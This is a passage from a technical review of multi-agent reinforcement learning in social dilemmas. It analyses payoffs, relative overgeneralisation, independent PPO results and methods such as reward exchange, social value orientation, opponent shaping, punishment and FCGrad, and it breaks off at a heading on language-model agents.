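Smaller changes to the reward can be enough. Peysakhovich and Lerer study agents that give weight α to the partner's payoff and 1 − α to their own, and prove that the basin of attraction of joint stag grows with α. In the game above, stag's lead becomes 5q − 3 + 4α, so agents that start by playing stag half the time move towards stag if α is above 1/8.

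Changing only one of the two agents can also be enough. Suppose one agent has α = 0.5 and both start by choosing stag 50% of the time. Stag then leads hare by 1.5 for that agent, while hare leads stag by 0.5 for its selfish partner. At first, the changed agent moves toward stag three times as fast as its partner moves toward hare. It soon chooses stag more than 60% of the time, after which stag pays better for its partner too. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's two-player policy-gradient experiments, changing one agent worked almost as well as changing both.

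Prosocial rewards worked less well in larger groups. In their weak-link game, each of five players chooses an effort level, which is subtracted from that player's reward, and everyone receives A times the lowest effort in the group. Even with several prosocial agents, the group sometimes did no better. A simplified version with efforts of 0 or 1 and A = 2 shows why. A player's effort matters only if the other four all make an effort, which has probability q⁴ if each does so independently with probability q. Under individual rewards, making an effort increases a player's expected reward only if 2q⁴ is above 1, so q must exceed 84%. Under the summed reward, the condition is that 10q⁴ is above 1, so q must still exceed 56%. Agents that start at 50% therefore stop making an effort under either reward.

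### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner), let q be the partner's probability of cooperating. Cooperation earns 3q on average, and defection earns 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defection is better by 1 + q whatever the partner does, so agents trained on their individual rewards learn mutual defection from any starting point where they still try both actions.

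Each agent's updates raise its own payoff but lower its partner's by more. If both cooperate half the time, each has an expected payoff of 2.25. An agent that lowers its probability of cooperating to 40% gains 0.15 if its partner doesn't change, and the partner loses 0.35. When both make this change, each ends up with only 2.04, even though both agents' data correctly showed that defecting gave a higher payoff.

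With the summed reward, cooperation earns 6q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + q and defection earns 5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 3q. Cooperation is now better by 3 − 2q, which is at least 1, so the agents learn to cooperate from any such starting point.

A better critic or a larger batch doesn't solve the dilemma under individual rewards, because it only makes the estimate of defection's lead over cooperation more accurate, and that lead, 1 + q, is always positive.

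### Relative overgeneralisation

In the individually rewarded stag hunt, both agents would have done best to hunt stag together. But each judged its actions by their average results with a partner that was still choosing at random, and stag averaged 2 while hare averaged 2.5. This is an example of relative overgeneralisation, which *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) defines as a preference for a worse Nash equilibrium over the best one that arises because the worse equilibrium's actions do better when paired with arbitrary actions by the other agents. The paper also argues that policy-gradient methods are susceptible to it because they search locally among joint actions.

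Defection in the one-step prisoner's dilemma is not an example, because it is the better action even against a perfectly cooperative partner.

Relative overgeneralisation can occur even when the agents share a reward. In an example from *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two agents each choose among actions A, B and C. The team gets 3 if both choose A, −6 if only one does and 0 otherwise. If the partner chooses A with probability q, an agent's expected reward is 3q − 6(1 − q) for A and −6q for B or C. The difference is 15q − 6, so A is better only if q is above 40%. Agents that start by choosing uniformly among the three actions choose A about 33% of the time, so they learn to avoid it.

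Without action C, and with the other payoffs unchanged, each agent starts with a 50% chance of choosing A and learns to choose it. Action C was never useful and only made the partner less likely to choose A at the start. A larger action set can therefore make coordination harder even when the extra actions are useless.

In the Climb Game, a standard test with three actions and a shared reward, agents can settle on a poor outcome in stages. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that agents which average their rewards over randomly acting partners first settle on C, because it has the highest average. If they still explore a little, one agent then finds that B earns more than C when its partner plays C, and the other follows it to B. Neither goes on to A, although the reward is highest when both choose A.

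A centralised critic doesn't help in these games because they have only one state, so it gets no extra information. Changing how agents respond to bad results can help. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) uses optimistic updates, which discount bad results that may be due to the partner's exploration. In the Climb Game and a similar penalty game, agents with these updates found the best joint action, while a baseline without them converged to a worse one.

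### A shared-reward hunt that independent PPO fails

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found the same weakness in independent PPO. An appendix to their StarCraft paper includes a larger stag hunt from *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019), in which eight agents hunt eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid. Each agent sees the 5 × 5 area around it and can move, stay still or try to catch an adjacent prey. The team receives a reward of 10 when two agents catch a prey together and a penalty when an agent tries to catch one alone. With a penalty of −2, independent PPO failed to learn the task. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that it is "in principle prone to relative overgeneralisation".

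A rough calculation suggests how this happens. Suppose two hunters stand beside the same prey, and consider only the current step. If the partner tries to catch it with probability q, trying earns 10q − 2(1 − q) on average. Holding back earns −2q, because the whole team is penalised for the partner's lone attempt. Trying therefore earns 14q − 2 more than holding back, so it is better when q is above about 14%. A random partner would exceed this threshold, since it has at most five available actions and so tries at least 20% of the time.

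But hunters that move at random are rarely in position together. Most early attempts are made alone and bring a penalty of 2, so the agents learn to try less often. If their networks are slow to distinguish being alone from having a partner in place, the probability of trying also falls when a partner is in place. Once that probability is below 14%, a hunter does better to hold back even with a partner in place.

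The size of the penalty made a large difference in the original experiments. With no penalty, VDN, which estimates the team's value as a sum of separate values for each agent, did as well as the paper's own method. VDN became less reliable as the penalty grew and failed completely at −1.5. At −2, VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learning all had a return of 0, the same as a team that never tries to catch anything. The paper's own method, which learns values for the joint actions of pairs of agents, solved the task in every run when it included every pair.

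Independent PPO did well in StarCraft despite this failure. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that a battle lasts long enough for agents to break a difficult joint decision into a series of easier ones. Two soldiers can attack the same enemy a second apart and both do damage, whereas two hunters must act in the same step. They also ask whether relative overgeneralisation matters much in practice. It probably matters most in tasks where agents must act simultaneously and are penalised for acting alone.

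### Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Repetition can make cooperation an equilibrium even when each agent receives only its own payoff. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. A player that always cooperates earns 3 per round, or 3/(1 − γ) in total. A player that defects now gets 5 once and 1 per round after that, or 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good if

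3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ

which means γ ≥ 0.5. At the common setting of γ = 0.99, cooperation is worth 300 and defection 104.

A policy can carry out this threat only if its input includes past actions. The previous round is enough, because a player can follow the rule of cooperating only if both players cooperated last time. A memoryless policy cooperates with the same probability after every history. An agent facing such a partner gains 1 + q each round by defecting and loses nothing later, so repeating the game does not remove the incentive to defect. Russell and colleagues prove that a population of memoryless policy-gradient learners converges to defection whether the agents change partners every round or keep the same one for the whole episode.

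Memory makes cooperation possible, but the agents still have to find it. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, study players that react to their partner's last move. Cooperating costs a player c and gives its partner a larger benefit b. Let r be the amount by which the partner becomes more likely to cooperate after the player cooperates instead of defecting, and let k be the partner's probability of cooperating after a defection. If the player cooperates in a fraction x of rounds, its partner cooperates in a fraction k + rx, and the player's average payoff is

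b(k + rx) − cx = bk + (br − c)x

Cooperating more increases an agent's reward only if r is greater than c/b. If the benefit is twice the cost, the partner must be more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. A new network that cooperates about half the time after any history has r close to 0. Its partner therefore learns to defect before either agent has learned to reciprocate.

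Mutual defection also remains one of many equilibria of the repeated game. The folk theorem states that in a long enough game, players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them at least what it could guarantee for itself. Repetition thus makes the prisoner's dilemma more like the stag hunt, in which a good equilibrium exists but learning often leads to a bad one.

### When independent learners do cooperate

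Three recent studies found conditions under which selfish, independent learners cooperate. None of them used PPO.

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 players with strategies drawn uniformly at random. Each player followed its exact payoff gradient against the whole population. When all players had the same learning rate, they converged to defection. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, the population converged to generous tit-for-tat, which answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. At first, players became less forgiving, but some slow learners were still strongly reciprocal when this phase ended. Cooperating with them gave higher payoffs, and the rest of the population gradually followed. Small random errors in the gradient had a similar effect in a large population with equal learning rates, but a single pair of learners still ended in mutual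 defection.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round games with independent A2C, a simpler actor-critic method without clipping. Each agent's network processed the whole history of the game. Each agent played half its episodes against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. Across ten seeds, these agents learned to cooperate. Agents that trained only against each other learned to defect, as did agents that were told at the start whom they faced.

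Weis and colleagues explain that an agent facing unknown opponents must work out their strategy during the game and adapt to it. Another learner can exploit this by making cooperation the adaptive agent's best response. When both agents do this, both are pushed towards cooperation. The researchers tested these steps one at a time with a second, model-based algorithm, so the evidence for this explanation is less direct for A2C.

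Russell and colleagues let memoryless agents change partners. Under one rule, a pair stays together only if both cooperated, and otherwise the learning agent draws a new partner from the population. In a two-round episode, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is

b × (variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population) − 2c

Keeping a cooperative partner is worthwhile only if the next draw might be worse, so the benefit depends on how much the agents differ. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, so b must be more than 8c, although longer episodes relax this condition. Russell and colleagues give the limit as 4c, which doesn't follow from their formula. If all agents share one network and receive identical inputs, the variance is zero and the rule has no effect.

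In all three studies, cooperation depended on variety among the agents' partners. A standard independent PPO experiment has little variety, because a few agents with the same algorithm and learning rate, and often the same network, train only against each other. Wolfe and Plotkin's players also began with widely varied strategies, whereas new networks all begin with close to a 50% chance of cooperating. These results give little reason to expect cooperation from independent PPO in its usual form, but they show that defection is not inevitable for selfish learners with memory.

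### Separating reward failures from learning failures

A poor outcome can come from the reward or from the learning process. To tell which, researchers can start the agents close to the good joint behaviour and continue training with the same rewards. If the agents move away from it, at least one of them can get more reward by doing so. If they stay, the good outcome is stable and ordinary training failed to reach it.

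The table applies this test to the one-step games. Each number is the expected payoff of the action that is best for the group minus the expected payoff of the alternative. A positive number means the agents move towards the good outcome.

| Game | Reward | Equal starting probabilities | Start at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | individual | −0.5 | +1.75 |
| Stag hunt | common | +3 | +7.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | individual | −1.5 | −1.95 |
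| Prisoner's dilemma | common | +2 | +1.1 |
| Three actions, −6 for choosing A alone | common | −1 | +8.25 |

Independent learners fail from both starting points only in the prisoner's dilemma with individual rewards. The reward causes that failure, so a designer has to change the payoffs or the rules of the game to remove it. In the three-action game, the agents already share a reward, so the failure comes entirely from learning. Better exploration, optimistic updates or a better starting policy could fix it.

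The individually rewarded stag hunt is also a learning failure by this test, since agents that start at 95% stay there. But changing the reward still solves it, by lowering the threshold below the usual starting point. So an improvement after changing the reward does not prove that the original reward made the good outcome unstable. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the kind of failure depends on the agents' inputs. Without memory, cooperation is unstable and agents leave it from any starting point. With memory and a high enough discount factor, two agents that already punish defection have no reason to stop cooperating, and the difficulty is learning to punish.

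## Welfare in social dilemmas, and methods meant to raise it

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Joel Leibo and colleagues, 2017) introduced the practice of classifying whole policies, rather than single moves, as cooperative or defecting. A game with more than one move is a sequential social dilemma if the average returns of these policies satisfy certain inequalities.

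### Fear, greed and Schelling diagrams

Guo and colleagues use a version of the inequalities for N agents. Let C(k) be a cooperator's average return when k agents cooperate in total, and D(k) a defector's. An agent with k cooperating partners then gets C(k + 1) if it cooperates too and D(k) if it defects. The conditions are:

- C(N) > D(0), so universal cooperation pays better than universal defection.
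- C(N) > C(1), so a cooperator does better among other cooperators than alone among defectors.
- D(k) > C(k + 1) when few partners cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both.

The paper prints slightly different indices in the last two conditions, but its diagrams use the ones given here. The prisoner's dilemma has both fear and greed. The stag hunt has only fear, because hunting hare gives a higher payoff than hunting stag alone but a lower one than hunting stag together.

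A Schelling diagram plots C(k + 1) and D(k) against k, the number of cooperating partners. Where D(k) is higher, an agent gains by defecting. If D(k) is higher when all partners cooperate, universal cooperation is unstable. If it is higher only when few or no partners cooperate, universal cooperation may be stable, but learning agents may fail to reach it.

To draw the diagrams, Guo and colleagues took cooperators from independent PPO runs with a common reward and defectors from runs with individual rewards. They mixed the two in different proportions and averaged the returns over 30 episodes. The diagrams showed fear in six of their nine games and mainly greed in the other three.

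These diagrams compare only two trained policies, so they can fail to show a temptation that neither policy exploits. In the game Coins, for example, an agent earns 1 for any coin and loses nothing by taking its partner's, although the partner then loses 2. An agent should therefore earn more by taking every coin within reach than by showing restraint, even against a considerate partner. This incentive is greed, yet the diagram for Coins showed fear without greed. The defectors had learned by playing other defectors and may have been poor at exploiting a considerate partner.

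### Independent PPO in nine social dilemmas

Guo and colleagues' nine games have two to seven agents, each of which sees an 11 × 11 area. The games run on a GPU, which makes long training runs practical. A billion steps of Coins take less than 3 hours, compared with an estimated 150 hours or more for two earlier training setups on the same hardware.

The table gives the group's mean return with independent PPO under individual and common rewards.

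| Game | Source of the dilemma | Individual reward | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Taking the partner's coin earns 1 and costs the partner 2 | 39 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | Apples regrow only near other apples | 67 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | The same, with apples in two rooms that have one entrance each | 71 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | The same, with two entrances per room | 69 | 342 |
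| Clean Up | Apples grow only if agents clean a river | 0 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | Iron pays a lone miner 1, while gold pays 8 each to two to four miners working together | 446 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | Some mushrooms reward the eater and others reward everyone else | 232 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | One token becomes three when an agent gives it away | 105 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Agents collect "cooperate" or "defect" tokens, which set their payoffs when they meet | 144 | 227 |

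The common reward gave higher welfare in every game. The agents shared a network in these runs, but separate networks produced nearly identical learning curves, so sharing a network doesn't explain the low returns under individual rewards.

In Coins, selfish agents collect about as many coins as cooperative ones. Under individual rewards, the two agents picked up about 101 coins of their own colours. If their return of 39 comes from the same runs, they must also have taken about 62 of each other's coins, since each of those lowers welfare by 1 (+1 for the taker and −2 for the other agent). That makes about 163 coins in total, close to the 164 that agents with a common reward collected, so the loss of welfare comes almost entirely from who took which coin.

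In Harvest, an empty spot regrows an apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two cells. The probability is 0.025 per step with three or more nearby, so regrowth takes 40 steps on average. It takes 200 steps with two nearby and 1,000 with one, and the patch never recovers once none are left. An agent that picks the last apple gets the whole reward, while all seven agents share the loss. If it leaves the apple, it cannot stop another agent from taking it. In the open version, about one apple remained on the map under individual rewards, compared with 24 under a common reward.

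One defector is enough to hurt everyone badly in the open version, because it empties patches that cooperators had left to regrow. In the closed version it takes more than one, because a lone defector that has stripped one room must find the entrance to the other before it can do more damage.

In Clean Up, apples grow more slowly as pollution builds up in a river, and eventually stop growing. (The printed formula swaps the labels of its two pollution thresholds, so taken literally it would make apples grow faster beside a dirtier river.) Cleaning earns no direct reward, and at least three agents must clean before apples grow, so an agent that cleans alone sees no benefit. Once the apples are gone, every action earns zero, and the policy gradient gives no information about which actions are better. As a result, the return was 0 in every run.

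Guo and colleagues also ran MAPPO, which did well in Clean Up and Mushrooms but worse than common-reward independent PPO in Harvest: Partnership and Gift Refinement. They list a common reward in their MAPPO settings for Clean Up, which is enough to explain why the MAPPO agents cleaned when independent PPO agents with individual rewards did not. Independent PPO also used larger batches, with 256 parallel games of 1,000 steps each, compared with 4 games of 100 steps for MAPPO. Comparing the two methods therefore doesn't isolate the effect of MAPPO's critic.

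### Reward exchange

Under reward exchange, each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents. Agent i then learns from

Uᵢ = s rᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] Σ rⱼ

where the sum runs over the other agents. What matters for incentives is the weight on another agent's reward relative to the agent's own, κ = (1 − s)/[(n − 1)s]. A ratio of κ = 0 gives individual rewards, and κ = 1 gives a common reward. In a game with seven agents, half-strength exchange (κ = 0.5) means that each agent keeps 25% of its reward and gives 12.5% to each of the others.

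In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, an agent whose partner cooperates effectively gets 3 + 3κ for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so greed disappears once κ reaches 2/3. If the partner defects, the agent effectively gets 5κ for cooperating and 1 + κ for defecting, so fear disappears once κ reaches 1/4. A partial exchange with κ between these two values therefore removes fear but not greed.

Guo and colleagues tried three intermediate ratios in all nine games. Six of them are shown here.

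| Game | κ = 0 | κ = 0.25 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0.75 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

The results for Coins match the incentives closely. An agent that takes its partner's coin gains 1, while the partner loses 2 and may also miss the 1 it would have earned by collecting the coin itself. The taker's net benefit is 1 − 2κ if the partner would have left the coin and 1 − 3κ if it would have collected it. In both cases the benefit is positive at κ = 0.25, but at κ = 0.5 it is zero or negative. The measured return jumps between these two ratios and hardly changes at higher ones.

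For each game, Guo and colleagues picked the smallest ratio that reached 95% of the best return. By this rule, Harvest: Open requires a full common reward, although κ = 0.75 came close, with a return of 393 (standard deviation 21) against a cutoff of 399.

The need for the full common reward is much clearer in Gift Refinement. Guo and colleagues suggest that the incentive to free-ride is especially strong there, but the rules of the game don't fully support this. An agent that gives away one token loses 1, and the recipient gains 3 by consuming the result. The giver's net benefit is therefore 3κ − 1, which is positive whenever κ is above 1/3. At κ = 0.75 an agent benefits from giving even if the recipient never gives anything back, yet the return was 342 instead of 505. The gap is more likely due to a learning failure. Consuming a token brings an immediate, certain reward, while giving one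 brings a reward only once another agent has consumed the gift, and a smaller κ weakens that delayed signal.

### Credit assignment and free-riding

In Clean Up, by contrast, all three intermediate ratios beat the common reward. The standard deviations were large at κ = 0.5 and κ = 0.75 (340 and 410), but the lead of 810 at κ = 0.5 is too big to dismiss easily. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which actions led to a reward.

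With a common reward, an agent's learning signal includes the apples that the six others eat. If the agents' harvests vary independently with the same standard deviation, the total has a standard deviation √7 ≈ 2.6 times that of a single harvest. At κ = 0.5, the factor is √(1 + 6 × 0.25) ≈ 1.6. Lowering κ makes the signal less noisy but also weakens the incentive to clean. If an agent loses c apples by cleaning for a while and the others gain B apples in total, cleaning raises that agent's reward when κB is greater than c. At κ = 0.5, B must be more than twice c, which is easy to satisfy when clean water feeds the whole group.

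A noisy common reward can also produce lazy agents, because standing still while the others harvest can look like a good action over a small batch. An agent that could do useful work lowers its own reward by idling, so better estimates of its contribution would fix the problem. Free-riding under individual rewards is different, because the idle agent gains by leaving the work to others.

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, found a strong case of lazy agents in the same version of Clean Up. They gave all seven agents separate networks and trained them with MAPPO to maximise the group's total return. Only two agents learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or did nothing. The group ate about 40 apples per episode, and its Gini coefficient, an inequality measure that is 0 when everyone has the same amount, was close to 0.8.

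Xu and colleagues replaced the sum of the agents' values V with the sum of their logarithms, and the agents ate about 120 apples, shared fairly evenly. The gradient of log V is the gradient of V divided by V, so each agent's advantage is weighted in proportion to 1/V. An extra apple therefore counts ten times as much for an agent that expects 2 apples as for one that expects 20. This keeps pushing the group towards better outcomes for the agents that get little.

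They also varied the weight that each agent gives to the others' log-values. Agents harvested the most apples at a weight of 0.7, fewer at 0.2, and the fewest at full weight. This fits the reward exchange results, where agents in Clean Up also did best with partial sharing.

However, training lasted only 300,000 steps, compared with 300 million in Guo and colleagues' settings, and each episode lasted only 100 steps. The large gap between the two objectives may therefore reflect how soon agents start to improve rather than how well they eventually perform.

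Because of the logarithm, adding the same constant to every payoff also changes the objective, even though the game stays strategically the same. If every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma rises by 1, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once each agent gives the other's log-payoff a weight of at least 0.29. If every payoff rises by 10, the required weight is 0.55. For reward exchange, the threshold is 2/3 in both cases.

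### Social value orientation

Social value orientation (SVO) is a term from psychology for how much people care about others' outcomes relative to their own. In the version that Guo and colleagues use, the balance of rewards at any moment is an angle,

θ(R) = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

which is 0° if only the agent itself earns anything, 45° if it earns the same as the others on average, and 90° if only the others earn. Each agent has a target angle θ*, and it learns from

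Uᵢ = rᵢ − w |θ* − θ(R)|

where w sets the strength of the penalty for missing the target. Guo and colleagues first tuned w with the target at 90° and then varied the target. They write that the collective return rises with the angle and is lowest at 0°. Their own figures don't support this in every game:

| Game | Plain individual reward | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
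| Harvest: Open | 67 | 80 | 69 | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 81 | 75 | 75 | 299 | 310 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 77 | 72 | 72 | 226 | 234 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 210 | 208 | 416 | 630 | 648 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 6 | 51 | 292 | 321 | 401 |

In all three versions of Harvest, returns fall between 0° and 45° before they rise sharply. Coop Mining also has its lowest return at 22.5°, though only by 2 points. The dips are small and could be noise, but moderate concern for others clearly doesn't help in Harvest. The formula suggests this is because a target of 45° is met whenever rewards are equal, even if all seven agents strip the orchard equally fast.

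Training with a target of 0° differs from training on individual rewards, although Guo and colleagues call the 0° setting individualistic. The penalty grows whenever the others earn more relative to the agent, so the agent gains by keeping their rewards down, which is closer to spite than to indifference. In Mushrooms, where some actions benefit everyone else, the return was 6 at 0° and 232 with plain individual rewards. A study that used the 0° setting as its selfish baseline would therefore overstate the benefit of altruism.

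At the other extreme, agents can become too reluctant to earn. With a target of 90°, w = 0.5 and angles in radians, an apple is worth only 1 − 0.5 × 1.57 ≈ 0.21 to an agent that eats it while the others get nothing. Guo and colleagues observe that altruistic Harvest agents may leave so many apples for others that fewer get eaten. These agents' return in the open version was 255, compared with 420 for independent PPO with a common reward.

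### Opponent shaping

Reward exchange and SVO change what an agent wants. Opponent shaping leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent learns, by taking into account how its actions will affect what others learn. The best-known method is learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. An ordinary independent learner improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its own value given both agents' current parameters. A LOLA agent instead improves

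V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂))

which is its value after the partner has taken one learning step of size η. Because that step depends on θ₁, the agent can adjust its own policy to steer its partner's learning.

Anticipating a partner's learning doesn't help in the one-step prisoner's dilemma. The more an agent cooperates, the faster its partner learns to defect, so an agent that anticipates this has an extra reason to defect. In the repeated game, a partner learns to cooperate if the agent reciprocates strongly enough, and a LOLA agent with memory can take this into account when it decides how strongly to reciprocate.

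LOLA needs the partner's parameters, or an estimate of them, and second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large networks. Altmann and colleagues include results for LOLA and a successor, POLA, in a two-agent coin game, where POLA agents took a larger share of their own coins than LOLA agents did. They copied both sets of results from earlier papers because of the computation required, so the results don't come from matched training runs.

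A LOLA agent is built to anticipate its partner's learning, whereas Weis and colleagues' A2C agents needed to train with varied partners before they learned to influence each other in a similar way.

### Incentives between agents

Other methods let agents reward or penalise each other. In one scheme, agents satisfied with an outcome send their neighbours a fixed token. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the token must be worth at least 1 to remove both fear and greed. If all payoffs are multiplied by ten, a token of 1 is far too small, although the dilemma hasn't changed.

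Altmann and colleagues designed a method called DRIVE to avoid this. After each step, an agent that did at least as well as its critic predicted sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward so far minus the reward it was sent. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts its reply from its own reward. With two agents, if a defector earns 5 from a partner whose average is 0, the partner replies with −5. The defector ends up with 0 and its partner with 5, so the defector no longer gains from exploiting its partner.

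Altmann and colleagues prove that this swap makes cooperation the dominant strategy, but the proof assumes that the partner's average payoff equals the exploited player's payoff, which is true only after repeated exploitation. If the partner has averaged 3 from mutual cooperation, a sudden defection brings a reply of 3 − 5 = −2. The defector is left with 3, the same as it would have earned by cooperating, so occasional defection is neither rewarded nor punished.

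In experiments with 20 runs per method, DRIVE's agents kept cooperating when the researchers rescaled the rewards during training, while cooperation under the fixed-token method often broke down. The naive baseline used a plain policy gradient, not PPO, and the paper presents the results as curves. Another baseline, inequity aversion, had little chance of working with the chosen settings. It subtracts α times the shortfall from an agent's reward when the agent earns less than others, and β times the excess when it earns more. In the prisoner's dilemma they tested, this removes greed only if β is at least 1/3, but the researchers used 0.05.

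DRIVE also relies on honest messages. An agent that reports a false difference could impose an undeserved penalty on a cooperative neighbour, and Altmann and colleagues list this as a weakness.

### Punishment

Punishment is itself a social dilemma, because punishing lowers the punisher's own reward while the whole group benefits from better behaviour. Independent learners that can choose to punish therefore often learn not to. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) replace that choice with a fixed rule.

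Each agent first trains a network to predict which actions by another agent would reduce its own reward the most. The agent treats an action as a defection if the network gives it more than an equal share of the probability. When another agent defects, the punisher loses up to c in reward and the defector loses up to δ, with larger amounts for more harmful actions. If punishment has not reduced defections recently, the agent punishes less often.

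Suppose five players in a public goods game each decide whether to put 1 into a pool that is tripled and then split equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own contribution and so loses 0.4. If the other four each fine a non-contributor δ, a player does better by contributing when 4δ is above 0.4, so when δ is above 0.1. The cost of punishing others doesn't affect this threshold, because a player bears it whether or not it contributes.

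Tang and colleagues compared the full method with two reduced versions in four games, with five seeds each. One version used an untrained prediction network, and the other always punished defections.

| Game | Full method | Untrained predictor | Always punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.63 | 0.01 | 24.62 |
| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag hunt | 18.96 | 0.01 | 18.96 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

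The method depended on recognising harmful actions. With an untrained predictor, welfare in the Coin Game was about zero, which is what agents get if they ignore the coins' colour, since half the coins then add 1 and half subtract 1. Adjusting how often agents punish, the feature in the method's name, made almost no difference when all agents used the method, but it reduced wasted punishment against partners that never changed their behaviour.

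These returns exclude the fines and the cost of imposing them, so they overstate welfare if agents still punish each other after training. The researchers set the fine for each game to outweigh the gain from defection. In the Coin Game it was 1.1, just above the 1 that a stolen coin earns. Choosing such a fine would be harder for a designer who knew less about the payoffs.

The naive baseline was independent A2C with an added punishment action, and its agents kept taking each other's coins. The method compared with it doesn't need to know the other agents' rewards, but each agent observes the others' actions and can directly reduce the reward they learn from. These abilities and the fixed rule for punishing change the game considerably, so the gain over A2C does not come from learning the same game better.

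### Algorithm or access to rewards

Many methods for social dilemmas give agents information about each other's rewards, which plain independent PPO with individual rewards doesn't have. In Guo and colleagues' results for Harvest: Open, independent PPO improved from 67 to 420 when each agent received the group's reward, with no change to the algorithm. A new method that uses others' rewards should therefore beat independent PPO with a common reward, and ideally also with partial exchange. In Clean Up, SVO at 90° has a return of 1,411, well above the 970 for a common reward but below the 1,780 for half-strength exchange.

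Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, included a more direct control. Their method, FCGrad, builds on independent PPO and gives each agent two critics, one for its own return and one for the group's average return. The agent computes a policy gradient from each. If the gradients broadly agree, it follows a weighted sum of them. If they conflict, it follows the gradient for whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other return.

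Suppose the gradient for an agent's own return is (1, 0) and the group gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). Their inner product is −0.6, so they conflict. If the agent's own return is the lower one, it moves in the direction

(1, 0) + 0.6 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48)

This still raises its own return and, for a small step, leaves the group's return unchanged. If the group's return is lower, the agent instead raises the group's return and, for a small step, leaves its own unchanged.

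Kim and Sycara prove that a small update of this kind lowers neither the agent's own return nor the group's average, but the proof covers only one agent's update at a time. The update doesn't protect the return of any particular partner, so when all agents update together, one agent's step can still reduce another's return. Their proof that all agents end up with equal returns also assumes that conflicts keep recurring, which they acknowledge may not hold in practice.

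FCGrad was tested on modified versions of Coins, Clean Up and Harvest, with four seeds. In Clean Up and Harvest, two of the four agents started closer to the apples. In Coins, 15 of every 16 coins belonged to the green agent. The control, called Weighted, had the same two critics and the same access to rewards but always used the weighted sum. The table gives the Gini coefficient, where lower means more equal.

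| Method | Coins | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO, individual reward | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Independent PPO, group reward | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Weighted | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In Coins and Clean Up, Weighted reduced inequality about nine-tenths as much as FCGrad did, relative to either kind of independent PPO. Most of FCGrad's improvement there came from combining individual and group rewards rather than from its rule for conflicts. In Harvest, Weighted's outcomes were slightly less equal than those of independent PPO with individual rewards, so FCGrad's improvement came from the conflict rule. Kim and Sycara used the same weights for both methods instead of tuning Weighted separately, which may have favoured FCGrad.

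However, agents can have equal returns and low welfare. Independent PPO with individual rewards looks fairly equal in Harvest because all the agents do badly. In the modified coin game, equalising returns also lowers welfare. If each agent takes only its own coins, 16 coins give the green agent a return of 15 and the red agent 1, for a welfare of 16. Each green coin the red agent takes adds 1 to its own return but reduces the green agent's by 3, because the green agent loses the coin and receives a penalty of 2. Their returns are equal when the red agent takes 3.5 of every 15 green coins, which leaves each with 4.5 and lowers welfare to 9. Kim and Sycara accept this loss because they set out to improve fairness, but a designer who cares only about welfare would prefer the unequal outcome.

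In Clean Up, FCGrad's average return was about the same as independent PPO's with the group reward, but the apples were shared much more evenly. Under independent PPO, one agent monopolised the apples while another mainly cleaned. In Harvest, FCGrad had the highest average return as well.

### Language-model agents

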